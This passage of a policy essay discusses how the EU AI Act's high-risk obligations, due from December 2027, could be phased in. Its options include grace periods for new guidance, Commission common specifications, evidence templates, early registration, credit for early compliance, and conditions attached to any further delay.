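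Providers know that their duties start on 2 December 2027, and they have one finished standard. That standard took three months from adoption in July 2026 to publication in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If the standards bodies finish the others by the end of 2026, as they planned, and the Commission again needs three months, providers will have them by about the end of March 2027. That would leave eight months to comply, about half the length of a typical NIS1 programme.

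### What could still change before December 2027

None of the following proposals requires moving the date again, and some need no new law.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to have support for companies in place "in due time" but does not specify how long that is. A fixed minimum period would be clearer. Authorities could, for example, agree not to fault a company for departing from guidance that is less than six months old. They could then hold a provider to the guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, due in September 2027, only from March 2028, while the duty itself would still start in December 2027. No institution seems to have proposed this. The telecoms associations' request for a full year after the standards comes closest, but it would have made the start date uncertain.

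Article 41 of the AI Act already lets the Commission write interim "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't produce standards, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows the standards. Writing and adopting them would take months, so the Commission would have to decide early in 2027. Stepping in might also annoy the standards bodies, whose experts the Commission still needs.

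Existing standards could fill part of the gap sooner. For NIS2, Čutura recommends that authorities accept them as proof of compliance and publish a table matching each legal requirement to the international standards that cover it. A similar table for the AI Act could start with ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. A company could use that standard to organise its work, but not to check whether its software ranks women fairly.

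Bisconti and Galisai suggest a common structure for the evidence that providers collect, with an index, set templates and a table linking each document to the legal provision it supports. This looks like the easiest useful step. A firm with 30 employees could start filling in the templates before the standards are final, and assessors could find each document in the same place every time.

Experience with NIS2 supports early registration, though the idea has no obvious sponsor. The Commission could invite providers to enter their systems in the EU database by June 2027 and tell each one within two months whether its system counts as high-risk. Italy's agency did something similar under NIS2, and many of the companies that registered turned out not to need listing. The answers would be useful because many AI products are borderline cases under the definition of high-risk. Early registration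 would fail if nobody had the staff to reply, and providers planning to use the exemption for existing products would have little reason to take part.

Credit for early compliance is the least developed idea. Through the AI Pact, the European Commission invites companies to follow the Act's main duties ahead of time, but joining is voluntary and gives them no legal protection. A stronger incentive would resemble the American system that let power plants cut pollution early and save the unused permits for later. A provider that documents its tests before December 2027 might be allowed to rely on them for two years, even if a new standard would require a different method. Lawmakers would have to exclude tests that turn out to be badly wrong, so that the credit doesn't protect the software that most needs fixing.

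Parts of this exist already. By August 2027 each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what they do in the sandbox. The European Parliament and Council also removed an obstacle to starting early when they confirmed in the Omnibus that providers may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin. A recruitment provider can therefore already run the most important test, which is the one for bias.

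### Does every concession invite another?

The strongest objection to all these designs is that once a deadline has been relaxed, companies and governments expect it to be relaxed again, prepare less, and then cite their lack of preparation as a reason for more time. The EU postponed its deforestation rules twice and its medical device rules several times. Governments have also sought leniency for themselves. In comments collected by the Council of the EU in early 2026, Ireland called fixed dates essential for companies. It also asked for further thought on a German suggestion to give states more time to decide who would supervise AI, or to hold off infringement procedures against those that were late.

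This objection holds for postponed deadlines, which reward companies that waited. It is less convincing against changes that keep the deadline. If fines start six months after a duty does, a company that does nothing saves at most six months of costs, and its customers can still ask why it isn't complying. Templates and early registration don't reduce the duty.

Refusing every concession is also risky. If companies reach a deadline without standards or supervisors, lawmakers will be under pressure to postpone it at the last moment, which is the worst option for companies that started early. DORA avoided this, but financial companies already had experienced supervisors, and most sellers of recruitment software do not.

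Lawmakers could also make waiting less attractive by putting conditions on any future delay, as they did for medical devices. If they postpone the high-risk rules again in 2027, they could limit the extra time to providers that had registered their systems and written a risk assessment by June of that year. Other providers would still have to comply on 2 December. The condition would work best if lawmakers announced it before anyone asked for a delay.
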